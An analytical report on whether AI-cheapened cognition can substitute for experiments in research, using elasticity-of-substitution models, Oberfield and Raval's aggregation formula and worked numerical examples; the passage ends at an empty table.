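# Micro and aggregate elasticities in research: can a shift toward mathematics, software and theory ease experimental bottlenecks?

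## What does it mean for thinking to replace experiments?

Scientific research combines thinking with experiments. Researchers read, reason, calculate, write code and decide what to test. They also grow cells, dose patients, run particle accelerators and wait for results. In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how readily one input can replace another. It now matters in practice for research because AI systems are lowering the price of thinking and increasing its supply, while many experiments take about as long as before.

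In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence". This means asking how much extra progress more intelligence brings, and which other inputs become scarce once intelligence is abundant. He compared the problem to that of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

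Cognition is the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiments are the trials and measurements that research also needs, including their equipment, materials and waiting time. In AI research, experiments are the computing runs that test ideas. The line between cognition and experiments is a little fuzzy. For example, a program that predicts a protein's shape does a job that once needed a measurement, but this report counts the prediction as cognition.

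### Mathematicians and drug developers

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its unreleased models. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. No step required a laboratory. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that every stage of research can be computational in mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science.

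Mathematicians do have to wait for results to be checked. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI withdrew three of these manuscripts because of a sign error the day after releasing them, and about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). But checking a proof is itself a form of thinking, and computers already do part of it. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes automatic verification as having removed a critical bottleneck in these fields. Lean cannot check whether a theorem is new or important, so some of the wait for expert review remains.

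Drug developers, by contrast, still need clinical trials even when AI shortens the earlier stages. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) describes the first drug with an AI-designed target and molecule to complete a Phase IIa trial, an early test of whether a drug works in patients. Its developers went from target to preclinical candidate in 18 months, compared with three to four years by traditional methods. The trial enrolled only 71 patients, and the drug still needs larger trials. Jean-Philippe Vert, who runs the biotechnology company Bioptimus, says in Technology Networks' *AI Is Accelerating Drug Discovery, but Patients Will Prove Its True Value* that companies now report spending less than two years on a stage that used to take five to seven. He expects too many candidates to reach clinical trials as a result.

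Thinking can still reduce the number of experiments needed in this field, mainly by improving the choice of what to test. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase II advancement rate of 45% for biotechnology companies built around AI, against 29% for the industry. If those rates held up, getting ten drugs past Phase II would take about 22 trials instead of about 35. The data are thin, and these companies may have picked easier targets, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the mechanism than as a measure of its size.

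Choosing better drugs to test does not make each trial shorter. Researchers studying osteoporosis have a rat model that predicts unusually well which drugs will work. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that final-stage (Phase III) trials for the disease succeed 83.7% of the time, against an average of 57.8%. These trials still typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures to occur.

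Computational substitutes for experiments have limits too. *Scaling Science* (2026) notes that programs that screen protein designs perform poorly on the flexible regions of antibodies and can introduce false positives. Researchers therefore still have to make the proteins and measure them.

### Complements and substitutes

The field-level elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily a field replaces experiments with thinking. It is the percentage change in the ratio of cognition to experiments when their relative price changes by 1%. If cognition becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a field with σ = 0.5 uses about 0.5% more cognition per experiment, and its spending on cognition falls relative to its spending on experiments. A field with σ = 2 uses about 2% more cognition per experiment and spends a larger share of its budget on cognition.

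Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes. Complements can still replace each other to some extent, though less and less well as one of them piles up, so the everyday sense of the word is a bit misleading.

Whether a field's elasticity is above or below 1 is not obvious in advance. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give an intuition for each case in AI research. More thinking could substitute for running more experiments, because researchers would design them more carefully and select the informative ones. But ideas eventually have to be tested, and planning can't supply the results. Both intuitions also apply to chemistry and medicine.

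### A formula for one field

The usual way to work with σ is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES:

Y = [α · E^ρ + (1 − α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the field's rate of progress, E the quantity of experiments and C the quantity of cognition. Each is a multiple of today's level, so E = C = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight α (alpha) then equals the field's experiment share, the fraction of its research cost that goes to experiments today, provided the field now spends its money where it does the most good. The exponent ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can substitute for the other. "Constant elasticity" is the strong assumption that σ stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes.

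Much of the literature on AI quotes ρ instead of σ. Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, give the conversion:

ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, or equivalently σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Complements therefore have a negative ρ and substitutes a positive one, with ρ = 0 at σ = 1. Confusing σ with ρ can make complements look like substitutes, because a value of 0.5 describes complements if it is σ (ρ = −1) but substitutes if it is ρ (σ = 2). Notation also varies. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, writes θ for ρ, and *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) flips the sign of ρ, with σ = 1/(1 + ρ), so a large positive ρ means strong complements.

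Now take a field with σ = 0.5, equal weights (α = 0.5) and a fixed quantity of experiments (E = 1). With ρ = −1 the formula becomes

Y = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/C)

Ten times the cognition gives Y = 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times the progress. A hundred times gives 1.98. With unlimited cognition, the term 0.5/C vanishes and Y = 1/0.5 = 2. Jones uses the same case to explain bottlenecks. If two inputs have equal weight and only one grows, the result levels off at twice its starting value, even if that input grows by many orders of magnitude.

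If a project takes one year of thinking and then one year of trials, thinking ten times as fast cuts the total from two years to 1.1, a speed-up of 1.8. Even instant thinking would leave the year of trials. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that relates the speed of a whole system to the speed of its parts. Jones notes that it corresponds to a ρ of −1, in which case the maximum speed-up is 1/α. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to science as a whole and finds a maximum speed-up of about ten if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence. The arithmetic is the same, but in that paper the slow tenth is insight, and the part that AI accelerates includes running assays and screening compounds.

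### Why the ceiling appears and disappears

A ceiling is the highest rate of progress attainable when cognition grows without limit and experiments stay fixed. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so C^ρ shrinks toward zero as C grows. This leaves only the experimental term, and progress approaches α^(1/ρ) · E. The ceiling rises in proportion to experiments and does not depend on the amount of cognition.

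At σ = 1 the formula becomes Y = E^α · C^(1 − α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Adding cognition can then raise progress without limit, although the gains can be slow. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in cognition yields a tenfold increase in progress. When σ is above 1, adding cognition could raise progress without limit even if the field ran no experiments.

The table applies the formula with equal weights and fixed experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the same ceilings for values of ρ from −1 to 0.

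| σ | ρ | Progress with 10× cognition | Progress with 1,000× cognition | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 31.6 | none |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

The rows differ by a factor of little more than two at ten times today's cognition, but by more than a hundred at a thousand times. A modest error in σ therefore hardly matters for the near future but can make a forecast about very abundant AI badly wrong. A modeller's starting assumption also matters, because setting σ = 1 rules out a ceiling. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) builds its growth model on σ = 1 between computing and scientists, then tests that assumption separately.

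In support of 0.5, Jones cites his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It found that the contributions of different people are complements in every field, with a ρ of about −1 in the median field (an elasticity of 0.5). This supports his choice only by analogy, because the study did not look at how cognition combines with experiments.

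The ceiling of 2 in the worked example assumes that the quantity of experiments stays fixed. Jones instead fixes the budget and lets the quantities change. In his example, again with ρ = −1, machines of unlimited productivity take over tasks that used to absorb a third of the budget, and he reports a limit of 2.25. The limit would have been 1.5 if the other inputs had stayed as they were, but the freed third of the budget buys 50% more of them, which raises it to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. By the same reasoning, the ceiling of 2 would rise to 4 if the money saved on thinking could buy more experiments at today's price. Whether it could depends on the experiment, since a lab can buy more pipetting robots fairly easily but can't pay to make a patient age faster.

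The value of σ can also change. Forethought warns that economists often estimate it from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two, while forecasts about AI extrapolate the result over many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because people invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Amodei expects something similar in biology, where intelligence might find ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now need live animals to learn. So a ceiling computed from today's σ is best read as a limit on research with today's methods.

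### From one field to all of research

If every field has such a ceiling, must research as a whole have the same one? In an invented example, two equally important fields both have σ = 0.5, and experiments make up 90% of costs in one and 10% in the other. With unlimited cognition, the experiment-intensive field can reach 1.1 times its present rate of progress, and the thought-intensive field can reach 10 times.

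The limit for the two fields together depends on how their advances combine. If overall progress is the plain average, the limit is about 5.6. If overall progress is only as fast as the slower field, the limit is 1.1. If the fields combine by the same rule as cognition and experiments did in the worked example, the limit is exactly 2, the same as for a single field with equal weights. None of this requires anyone to change jobs, but funders and researchers could also move effort between the fields. The gain from doing so depends on how much experiment shares differ and how readily one field's advances substitute for another's.

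"Overall progress" therefore has to mean the combined result of advances in all fields by some stated measure. Jones deliberately leaves the measure open, so it can be productivity, health or national security, and as narrow as the structure of one protein or as broad as human longevity. AI capability is another candidate. The same burst of theorems and software could count as a large acceleration of research on one measure and as almost nothing on another. A count of new results would have jumped on October 6, 2026, with no change in any experimental field, but longevity would not have changed. Jones gives a reason to expect longevity to be hard to increase. People depend on many organs, and the failure of any one can kill them, so a much longer life requires progress against cancer, heart disease, dementia and many other conditions at once. He makes a similar argument about productivity,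 which he expects to depend more on the slow areas than on the fast ones.

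## How can research as a whole be more flexible than each of its fields?

When thinking gets cheaper, research can change in two ways. A drug developer can do more modelling before each trial, which is substitution within a field. Funders can also move money between drug trials and mathematics, in either direction, which is reallocation between fields. The field-level elasticity, σ, measures only substitution within a field. The aggregate elasticity, σ_agg, is the same measure for research as a whole, so it includes both responses.

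Economists met this problem first in manufacturing. A factory can replace workers with machines, and its customers can also switch from labour-intensive goods to machine-intensive ones. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, derived a formula that combines the two responses, and they credit the case of two goods to Kazuo Sato's 1975 book *Production Functions and Aggregation*. With experiments in the place of capital and cognition in the place of labour, the formula is

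σ_agg = (1 − χ)σ + χε

The between-field elasticity, ε (epsilon), measures how readily advances in one field substitute for advances in another. The heterogeneity index, χ (chi), ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much experiment shares differ between fields. So σ_agg is a weighted average of σ and ε and always lies between them.

### Deriving the formula

Field i has experiment share α_i and accounts for a share θ_i of all research spending. The experiment share of research as a whole is then the weighted average α = Σθ_i·α_i. The next step is to calculate how much α changes when cognition gets 1% cheaper relative to experiments. The size of this change shows how flexible research is as a whole.

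Start inside one field. It uses σ% more cognition per experiment at a price 1% lower, so its spending on cognition changes by (σ − 1)% relative to its spending on experiments, which is a fall if σ is below 1. The field's experiment share therefore rises, by

α_i(1 − α_i)(1 − σ) percentage points.

With σ = 0.5, a field that spends 60% of its money on experiments would go from 60% to 60.12%.

Cheaper cognition also changes the relative cost of advances in different fields. When the price of cognition falls by 1%, the cost of an advance in field i falls by (1 − α_i)%, because 1 − α_i is the fraction of the field's cost that goes to cognition. (Economists call this Shephard's lemma.) The average cost across all research falls by (1 − α)%. An advance in field i therefore gets cheaper relative to the average by (α − α_i)%, which is positive for thought-intensive fields and negative for experiment-intensive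 ones.

How far funders respond depends on ε. They buy ε(α − α_i)% more advances in field i, relative to the average, and pay (α − α_i)% less for each. The field's share of all research spending therefore changes by

(ε − 1)(α − α_i) percent.

Adding up the changes inside fields and the changes in their sizes gives the total change in α, in percentage points:

(1 − σ)·Σθ_i·α_i(1 − α_i) − (ε − 1)·Σθ_i(α_i − α)²

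The definition of σ_agg gives a second expression for the same change. Research as a whole follows the rule for a single field, with σ_agg in the place of σ, so α must also rise by α(1 − α)(1 − σ_agg). To make the two expressions comparable, define the heterogeneity index as

χ = Σθ_i(α_i − α)² / [α(1 − α)]

The numerator is the variance of experiment shares, weighted by spending. The denominator is the largest value that variance could take for a given α, which it reaches if every field uses either experiments alone or cognition alone. If all fields have the same experiment share, χ is 0. Dividing both expressions by α(1 − α) leaves

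1 − σ_agg = (1 − χ)(1 − σ) + χ(1 − ε)

which rearranges into the formula.

σ can differ between fields. In their more general version, Oberfield and Raval replace the single σ with a weighted average in which each unit's σ has weight θ_i·α_i(1 − α_i). Fields that mix the two inputs fairly evenly get the most weight, and a field of pure thinking gets none because it has no experiments to replace.

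### When the aggregate is higher and when it is lower

Subtracting σ from both sides of the formula gives σ_agg − σ = χ(ε − σ). Research as a whole is more flexible than its fields only if the fields differ (χ above 0) and ε is larger than σ. If the fields differ and ε is smaller than σ, it is less flexible. If ε and σ are equal, differences between fields don't affect σ_agg. This is why the two invented fields with experiment shares of 90% and 10% had the same ceiling as a single field when they combined with an elasticity of 0.5.

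For a less extreme case, suppose that 30% of research spending goes to fields with an experiment share of 0.1 and 70% to fields with an experiment share of 0.6, and that σ is 0.5 everywhere. The overall experiment share is then 0.45. The spending-weighted variance of the experiment share is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.7 × 0.15² = 0.0525, and dividing it by 0.45 × 0.55 gives a χ of about 0.21. The table shows the aggregate elasticity for several values of ε. Its last column shows how the thought-intensive fields' 30% share of spending changes if cognition gets 10% cheaper.

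| ε | σ_agg | Thought-intensive fields' share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 29.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 29.8% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 30.0% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 31.1% |
| 2.86 | 1.00 | 32.1% |
| 4 | 1.24 | 33.4% |

The aggregate elasticity passes 1 only when ε is nearly 3, which would mean that a theorem or a piece of software is a rather good replacement for an experimental discovery. The general condition is

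ε > 1 + (1 − σ)(1 − χ)/χ

and it becomes much harder to meet as χ shrinks. With σ still at 0.5, a χ of 0.1 requires an ε above 5.5. A large χ makes the condition easier, but while σ is below 1, ε always has to be above 1.

The flexibility of research as a whole depends on the size of the thought-intensive fields as well as on how much they differ from the others. If they received 5% of spending in this example instead of 30%, χ would drop to about 0.05 and σ_agg at ε = 2 would be 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 of a single field. Even a field that needs no experiments can add little flexibility to research as a whole if it receives a tiny share of today's budget.

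In the table's ε = 1 row, σ_agg is 0.61 instead of 0.5, even though every field keeps a fixed share of spending and no money moves between fields. This is because the thought-intensive fields already spend nine-tenths of their money on thinking. When thinking gets 1% cheaper, the same budget buys them nearly 1% more of it, even though they can't easily replace experiments with thinking. So part of the extra flexibility of research as a whole comes from having some fields that barely need experiments, and it requires no action from funders.

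### Which fields gain money

When cognition gets cheaper, thought-intensive fields gain a larger share of spending only if ε exceeds 1. If ε is below 1, they lose share, even though their costs have fallen the most.

When salt gets cheaper, people don't eat much more of it, and they spend the savings on other food. Similarly, if society wants theorems and treatments in fairly fixed proportions, cheaper theorems would free up money for treatments. Funders would move that money to laboratories and clinics, where the bottleneck is.

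A field's share of spending can fall while its share of advances rises. With ε = 0.5 in the example above, a 1% fall in the price of cognition lowers the cost of an advance by 0.9% in the thought-intensive fields and by 0.4% in the others, a difference of 0.5 percentage points. Relative to the others, the thought-intensive fields then produce about 0.25% more advances but receive about 0.25% less money. Research would therefore appear to be shifting toward theory if measured by papers, but away from it if measured by grants.

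When ε is between σ and 1, research as a whole is more flexible than its fields, but money flows toward experiments. A shift of money toward mathematics, software and theory requires ε to exceed 1.

The direction in which spending shifts is therefore evidence about ε, which is otherwise hard to observe in research. If AI made thinking cheaper and nothing else changed, a rise in thought-intensive fields' share of spending would suggest that ε is above 1, and a fall would suggest that it is below 1. The size of the shift would give a rough value for ε. In the example, a rise from 30% to 31.1% after a 10% price cut implies an ε of 2.

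Other things do change, which is also a difficulty for economists who study how whole economies shift from one sector to another. *Capital-Labor Substitution, Structural Change and Growth* (2015) lists differences in factor proportions between sectors, the counterpart of differences in experiment shares, as one force behind such shifts. Another is technical change that favours a particular sector. The formula for research assumes that cognition gets cheaper by the same percentage in every field. If AI systems improve faster at proving theorems than at reasoning about cells, the cost of mathematics falls by more than its experiment share would predict, and an estimate of ε that ignored this would be wrong.

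Money can move toward thought-intensive fields without experiments becoming less of a constraint. With ε = 2 in the example, the thought-intensive fields gain share, but experiments' share of all research spending still rises from 45% to about 45.5%, because σ_agg is below 1. That share would fall only if σ_agg exceeded 1.

### What Oberfield and Raval found in American factories

The best evidence on how the formula works in practice comes from US manufacturing. To find out why workers' share of income had fallen in that sector, Oberfield and Raval needed the aggregate elasticity between capital and labour. This is difficult to estimate directly from national data because technology changes at the same time as wages, so they built their estimate up from individual plants.

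Their main source was the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. They took their estimates of the plant-level elasticity, σ, from earlier work by Raval, who compared plants in places with different wages. If σ is 0.44, the basic estimate for 1987, plants in an area with 10% higher wages should use about 4.4% more capital per unit of labour, and their ratio of capital costs to labour costs should be about 5.6% lower. Wage differences between areas persist for decades, so this comparison shows how plants adjust in the long run.

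Such a comparison can mislead if wages are high in some places because workers or plants there are more productive in ways that the data miss, which would push the estimate toward 1. To guard against this, Oberfield and Raval used instruments, which are variables that affect wages but, by assumption, have no other connection to how a plant chooses its inputs. One set was climate and geography, since people accept lower pay to live somewhere pleasant. Other instruments used how industries outside manufacturing were doing nationally, which changes what local factory workers could earn elsewhere. The estimates with instruments ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, close to those without. Adding controls for the firm that owns each plant gave higher values, 0.55 to 0.65, but these could be artificially high if firms set similar wages across all their plants. Oberfield and Raval settle on an overall range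 of roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

They inferred the elasticity of demand, which plays the role of ε, from prices. A plant whose customers can easily go elsewhere can't charge much more than its costs. In their model the ratio of revenue to cost equals ε/(ε − 1), so revenue 25% above cost implies an ε of 5. The 1987 values ranged from 3 to 7 across industries.

Despite these high elasticities of demand, the aggregate elasticity was not far above the plant-level one, because plants in the same industry tend to use fairly similar mixes of capital and labour. The heterogeneity index averaged only about 0.1 and stayed below 0.2 in every industry. An index of 0.2 would have required the spread in the ratio of capital costs to labour costs to be more than three times as wide as it was. The 0.21 in the worked example is thus higher than the index of any US manufacturing industry in 1987.

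Materials weakened reallocation further. They made up about half of a plant's costs, so a change in wages or capital costs changed its total costs, and hence its sales, by less than it would have otherwise. Allowing for this reduced the effective ε to 2.9 on average. Putting the averages into the formula gives 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.68, which matches the average that Oberfield and Raval report for industries. In research, administration and buildings are a rough counterpart to materials, to the extent that their cost doesn't depend on the price of thinking or of experiments.

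They then applied the formula again to combine the industries into total manufacturing. Between industries, the heterogeneity index was even smaller, at 0.07, and the elasticity of demand was about 1, since people switch between brands of chair more readily than they replace chairs with chemicals. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 0.72 for all manufacturing in 1987 and 0.5 to 0.7 over the period from 1972 to 2007. Their summary attributes roughly a third of all substitution to reallocation, though the share in 1987 was 42%.

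The second step is the better guide to research. Oncology and number theory are more like chairs and chemicals than like two brands of chair, so there's no good reason to use values of 3 to 7 for ε. The comparison with rival brands fits better within a field. Computational and laboratory methods for finding a protein's structure compete to answer the same question, and a change in their relative costs could shift a lot of work from one to the other.

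### Chile, Colombia and India

An earlier version of the study, published under the same title (Oberfield and Raval, 2014), found higher aggregate elasticities in countries where producers differ more. It applied the method to about 5,000 plants a year in Chile, 7,000 in Colombia and 30,000 in India. The aggregate elasticity was 0.84 in Chile and Colombia and 1.11 in India, compared with about 0.7 in the United States.

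India's aggregate elasticity exceeds 1, although the elasticity of its individual plants is about one-half. The average heterogeneity index was 0.30 in India, three times the American value, and 0.15 in Chile. Greater heterogeneity explains about 70% of the gap in aggregate elasticity between India and the United States, and about the same share of the gap between Chile and the United States. In Colombia, a different mix of industries and a lower share of materials also contributed.

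But these are calculations more than measurements. Oberfield and Raval assumed American elasticities for matching industries and changed only the make-up of the manufacturing sector. They did not estimate how Indian plants or customers respond to prices. The comparison shows that realistic differences between producers are large enough to lift an aggregate elasticity above 1, if customers are as willing to switch as Americans are. For the United States, the 2014 version of the paper has the aggregate elasticity rising slightly between 1972 and 2007, from 0.67 to 0.75, while the 2021 version has it falling. Differences of about 0.1 in such estimates probably don't mean much.

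### Counting reallocation twice

The sector's mix of inputs can also change without any plant changing its methods, because when wages rise, labour-intensive plants may shut and capital-intensive ones may open. Oberfield and Raval add a term for this to the formula, but their estimates of σ already contain much of the effect. Comparing high-wage and low-wage areas picks up differences in which plants exist as well as in how a given plant operates, so adding entry and exit separately would count the same reallocation twice.

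For this reason they treat their main estimate as an upper bound when plants can open and close. They calculated a lower bound by following the same plants over time, which gave a long-run elasticity of 0.34 and a short-run one of 0.21. Averaged across years, the resulting range for manufacturing as a whole is 0.35 to 0.65.

The same mistake is possible when applying the formula to research. Suppose someone estimates σ for "biology" by comparing countries where scientists are expensive with countries where they are cheap. The estimate would include shifts from wet-lab to computational biology, and the closing of some laboratories and opening of others. Combining it with a χ calculated from differences between branches of biology would count those shifts twice, in σ and in χε. To avoid this, σ, χ and ε must refer to the same units. If the units are broad fields such as biology, σ should include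 everything that happens inside biology, and χ only the differences between broad fields.

New methods that suit abundant cognition could also raise the elasticity over time. Oberfield and Raval model the equivalent process for capital and labour, with innovation that responds to prices, and find that an aggregate elasticity below 1 rises in the long run but stays below 1. This theoretical result depends on the model, but it suggests some caution about hoping that new methods alone will turn complements into substitutes.

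### From factories to fields of research

Applying the formula to research is an analogy, and some of its assumptions fit research less well than they fit factories. The most important difference is in ε, which must be above 1 in the model of competing plants because a firm with less elastic demand could always earn more by raising its price. So for plants with a σ below 1, reallocation can only increase overall flexibility. Because research fields don't set prices, their ε could be lower, for example 0.2, and research as a whole could be less flexible than its fields.

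Factories have customers who notice prices, but most research has funders, who don't see a price for a theorem. In *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*, Baqaee and Farhi (2018) set out more general conditions for this kind of aggregation. They assume that inputs go where they are worth most, and show that a competitive market and an ideal planner would then make the same choices. The formula could therefore hold for research without a market, as long as funders act roughly like that planner. Grant committees that preserve last year's budget shares would behave as if ε were 1, whatever its true value. A constant spending share could then reflect habit and be weak evidence of how well advances in different fields replace each other.

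Misallocation does not necessarily invalidate the formula. Oberfield and Raval tested a case in which they assumed that all differences in plants' capital shares came from hidden constraints on what plants could buy. The aggregate elasticity stayed at 0.71 for 1987 and rose from 0.75 to 0.91 for 1997. Research may well be further from an efficient allocation than manufacturing is, but nobody seems to have done the equivalent calculation for research.

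Another assumption is constant returns, meaning that a field with twice the cognition and twice the experiments makes twice the progress. This is doubtful for research, where a second team often duplicates the work of the first. The 2014 version contains a formula for other cases. If doubling all inputs multiplies output by 2^γ, then an effective elasticity x replaces ε, where

(x − 1)/x = γ(ε − 1)/ε

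With γ = 0.5, an ε of 2 falls to an effective elasticity of 1.33, and σ_agg in the worked example falls from 0.82 to 0.68. An ε of 0.5 would rise to 0.67. Diminishing returns pull the effective elasticity toward 1 because fields become less productive per dollar as they gain funding and more productive as they lose it. This weakens the case for either a large gain or a large loss from reallocation.

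The formula treats "experiments" as one input that any field can buy at a common price. Economists argued for two decades over the same simplification for capital. Joan Robinson opened the dispute in 1953 by calling the aggregate production function a "powerful tool of miseducation", as Baqaee and Farhi recount, and her side eventually proved that different machines can't always be added up into a single quantity of capital. Most economists kept adding them up because it was useful. Experiments are at least as varied as machines. The assumption is reasonable for money that funders have yet to spend, since they can choose which kinds of experiment to fund, but it is poor for equipment that already exists, since a biologist can't use time on a telescope. If each kind of experiment is really a separate input, no single σ_agg covers them all, because the two-input definition can't be extended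 unambiguously to several inputs.

Fields also use one another's results. In the formula, fields produce separate advances that combine only in overall progress, but a statistician's new method may become an input to a clinical trial. Baqaee and Farhi allow for any pattern of such links, though their formulas are more complicated. Where thought-intensive fields mainly serve experimental ones, moving effort into them could help the experimental fields directly, in addition to replacing their results.

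σ_agg describes the response to a small change in prices from today's starting point. As cognition gets cheaper, the experiment shares and spending shares change, which changes χ and therefore σ_agg. In the multi-sector model of Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou's *Endogenous Aggregate Elasticity of Substitution* (2007), the aggregate elasticity of a whole economy also varies, and it tends to rise as the economy develops. Hendrik Houthakker had shown in 1955 that plants with no ability to substitute can add up to an aggregate with an elasticity of exactly 1 if their productivities follow a particular distribution. Because σ_agg can change, Forethought's warning about extrapolating σ far beyond the data applies to it as well.

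## When does shifting effort remove a bottleneck, and when does it only raise the ceiling?

In a single field, an elasticity above 1 means that there is no ceiling, but research as a whole can have an elasticity above 1 and still have a ceiling. In the earlier example, where thought-intensive fields receive 30% of spending, σ_agg is 1.24 if ε is 4, yet research can't exceed about 30 times today's rate of progress.

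This happens because σ_agg holds only near today's mix of inputs. Oberfield and Raval deliberately avoid deriving an aggregate formula, and Baqaee and Farhi note that an aggregate of CES units is typically not itself CES. So today's σ_agg can't simply be put into the single-field formula.

### How the aggregate elasticity moves as cognition gets cheap

In that example, experiments make up 10% of costs in the thought-intensive fields and 60% in the others, and σ is 0.5 everywhere. Suppose the price of cognition, relative to experiments, falls to a fraction p of its present level. The experiment share of field i becomes

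α_i / [α_i + (1 − α_i)·p^(1 − σ)]

and the cost of an advance there, relative to today, becomes

c_i = [α_i + (1 − α_i)·p^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ)).

The field's share of all spending is then proportional to its present share times c_i^(1 − ε). The table shows χ, σ_agg and the thought-intensive fields' share of spending for two values of ε.

| Price of cognition | Share (ε = 2) | χ | σ_agg | Share (ε = 4) | χ | σ_agg |
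|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 30% | 0.21 | 0.82 | 30% | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| 1/10 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.96 | 95% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 1/100 | 83% | 0.10 | 0.65 | 99.8% | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1/1,000 | 91% | 0.02 | 0.53 | almost 100% | under 0.001 | 0.50 |

With ε = 2, σ_agg first rises as the price of cognition falls, because money divides more evenly between two groups of fields that still differ a lot. Then χ falls, and σ_agg drops back toward 0.5, the value for a single field. With ε = 4, the drop starts sooner, and a tenfold fall in the price of cognition lowers σ_agg from 1.24 to 0.75.

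Part of the fall in χ comes from money becoming concentrated in one group of fields, and the rest comes from changes in the experiment shares themselves. If σ is below 1, any field that needs experiments spends nearly its whole budget on them once thinking costs almost nothing. The experiment shares of these fields therefore all approach 1, and χ approaches 0. Fields still differ in how many experiments an advance takes, but cheaper cognition no longer changes the relative cost of their advances, so it gives funders no further reason to move money.

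Moving effort can still help a lot before that point. With unlimited cognition and a fixed total of experiments, the ceiling in this example is about 14 times today's progress for ε = 2 and 30 times for ε = 4. If every field had to keep the experiments it has now, the ceilings would be 3.4 and 3.8 times today's progress.

### Three fields with no substitution

The effect is easiest to see when thinking can't replace experiments at all within a field (σ = 0). Suppose an advance takes 1 experiment in the first field, 0.5 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The three fields share 100 experiments, and cognition is unlimited.

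Advancing all three fields by one unit each takes 1.6 experiments in total. If the fields advance equally, 100 experiments therefore produce 100/1.6 = 62.5 units in each, or 187.5 in total. If advances are interchangeable, moving all 100 experiments to the third field raises the total to 1,000 units. If society needs the advances in equal amounts, moving experiments gains nothing, because an extra unit in one field is useless without matching units in the other two.

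Intermediate cases depend on ε. The best division gives each field a share of the experiments proportional to a^(1 − ε), where a is the number of experiments that field needs per unit. Overall progress in the table is a CES index that weights the three fields equally, scaled so that 62.5 units in each field count as 187.5.

| ε | Experiments in the third field | Ceiling | Gain over equal advances |
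|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 6% | 187.5 | none |
| 0.5 | 16% | 220 | 1.2 times |
| 1 | 33% | 271 | 1.4 times |
| 2 | 77% | 433 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 99.8% | 760 | 4.1 times |
| unlimited (interchangeable) | 100% | 1,000 | 5.3 times |

Shifting effort therefore raises the ceiling about fivefold at best, but doesn't remove it. Even the third field needs a tenth of an experiment for each advance, and total advances can't exceed the number of experiments divided by the smallest number needed per advance in any field. Going beyond 1,000 advances would take more experiments, a new method that needs fewer of them, or another field.

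Reallocation also yields a smaller gain when a research system already puts much of its equipment where it is most productive. If the 100 experiments had started out split equally among the three fields, they would already be producing 433 units, and moving them all to the third field would multiply that total by only 2.3.

### A field that needs no experiments

Now add a field of pure thought. Its advances, T, grow without limit as cognition does. Let Z be the combined progress of the experimental fields, which can't exceed some maximum while experiments stay fixed, and let v be the weight of the new field in overall progress. With s = (ε − 1)/ε, overall progress is

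Y = [v·T^s + (1 − v)·Z^s]^(1/s).

This is the single-field formula with T replacing cognition, Z replacing experiments and ε replacing σ, so the same limits apply. If ε is above 1, Y is at least v^(1/s)·T, so it has no upper limit as T grows.

If ε equals 1, the formula becomes Y = T^v · Z^(1 − v). Y also grows without limit in this case, provided the experimental fields make some progress.

If ε is below 1, the term in T vanishes as T grows, and Y can't exceed (1 − v)^(1/s)·Z. The field of pure thought therefore multiplies the ceiling of the experimental fields by a constant but doesn't remove it.

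Reallocation can therefore remove the bottleneck only if some field can advance without experiments and its advances substitute for those of other fields with an elasticity ε of at least 1. This elasticity must stay at or above 1 even when that field has advanced far beyond the others. If the first thousand theorems are good substitutes for laboratory results but the next million are not, ε falls below 1 and a ceiling returns.

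The dividing line at ε = 1 is much less sharp in practice than in theory. Suppose pure thought has a weight of 5% and all other fields stay at their present level.

| ε | Overall progress if the thought-only field advances 1,000 times as fast | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
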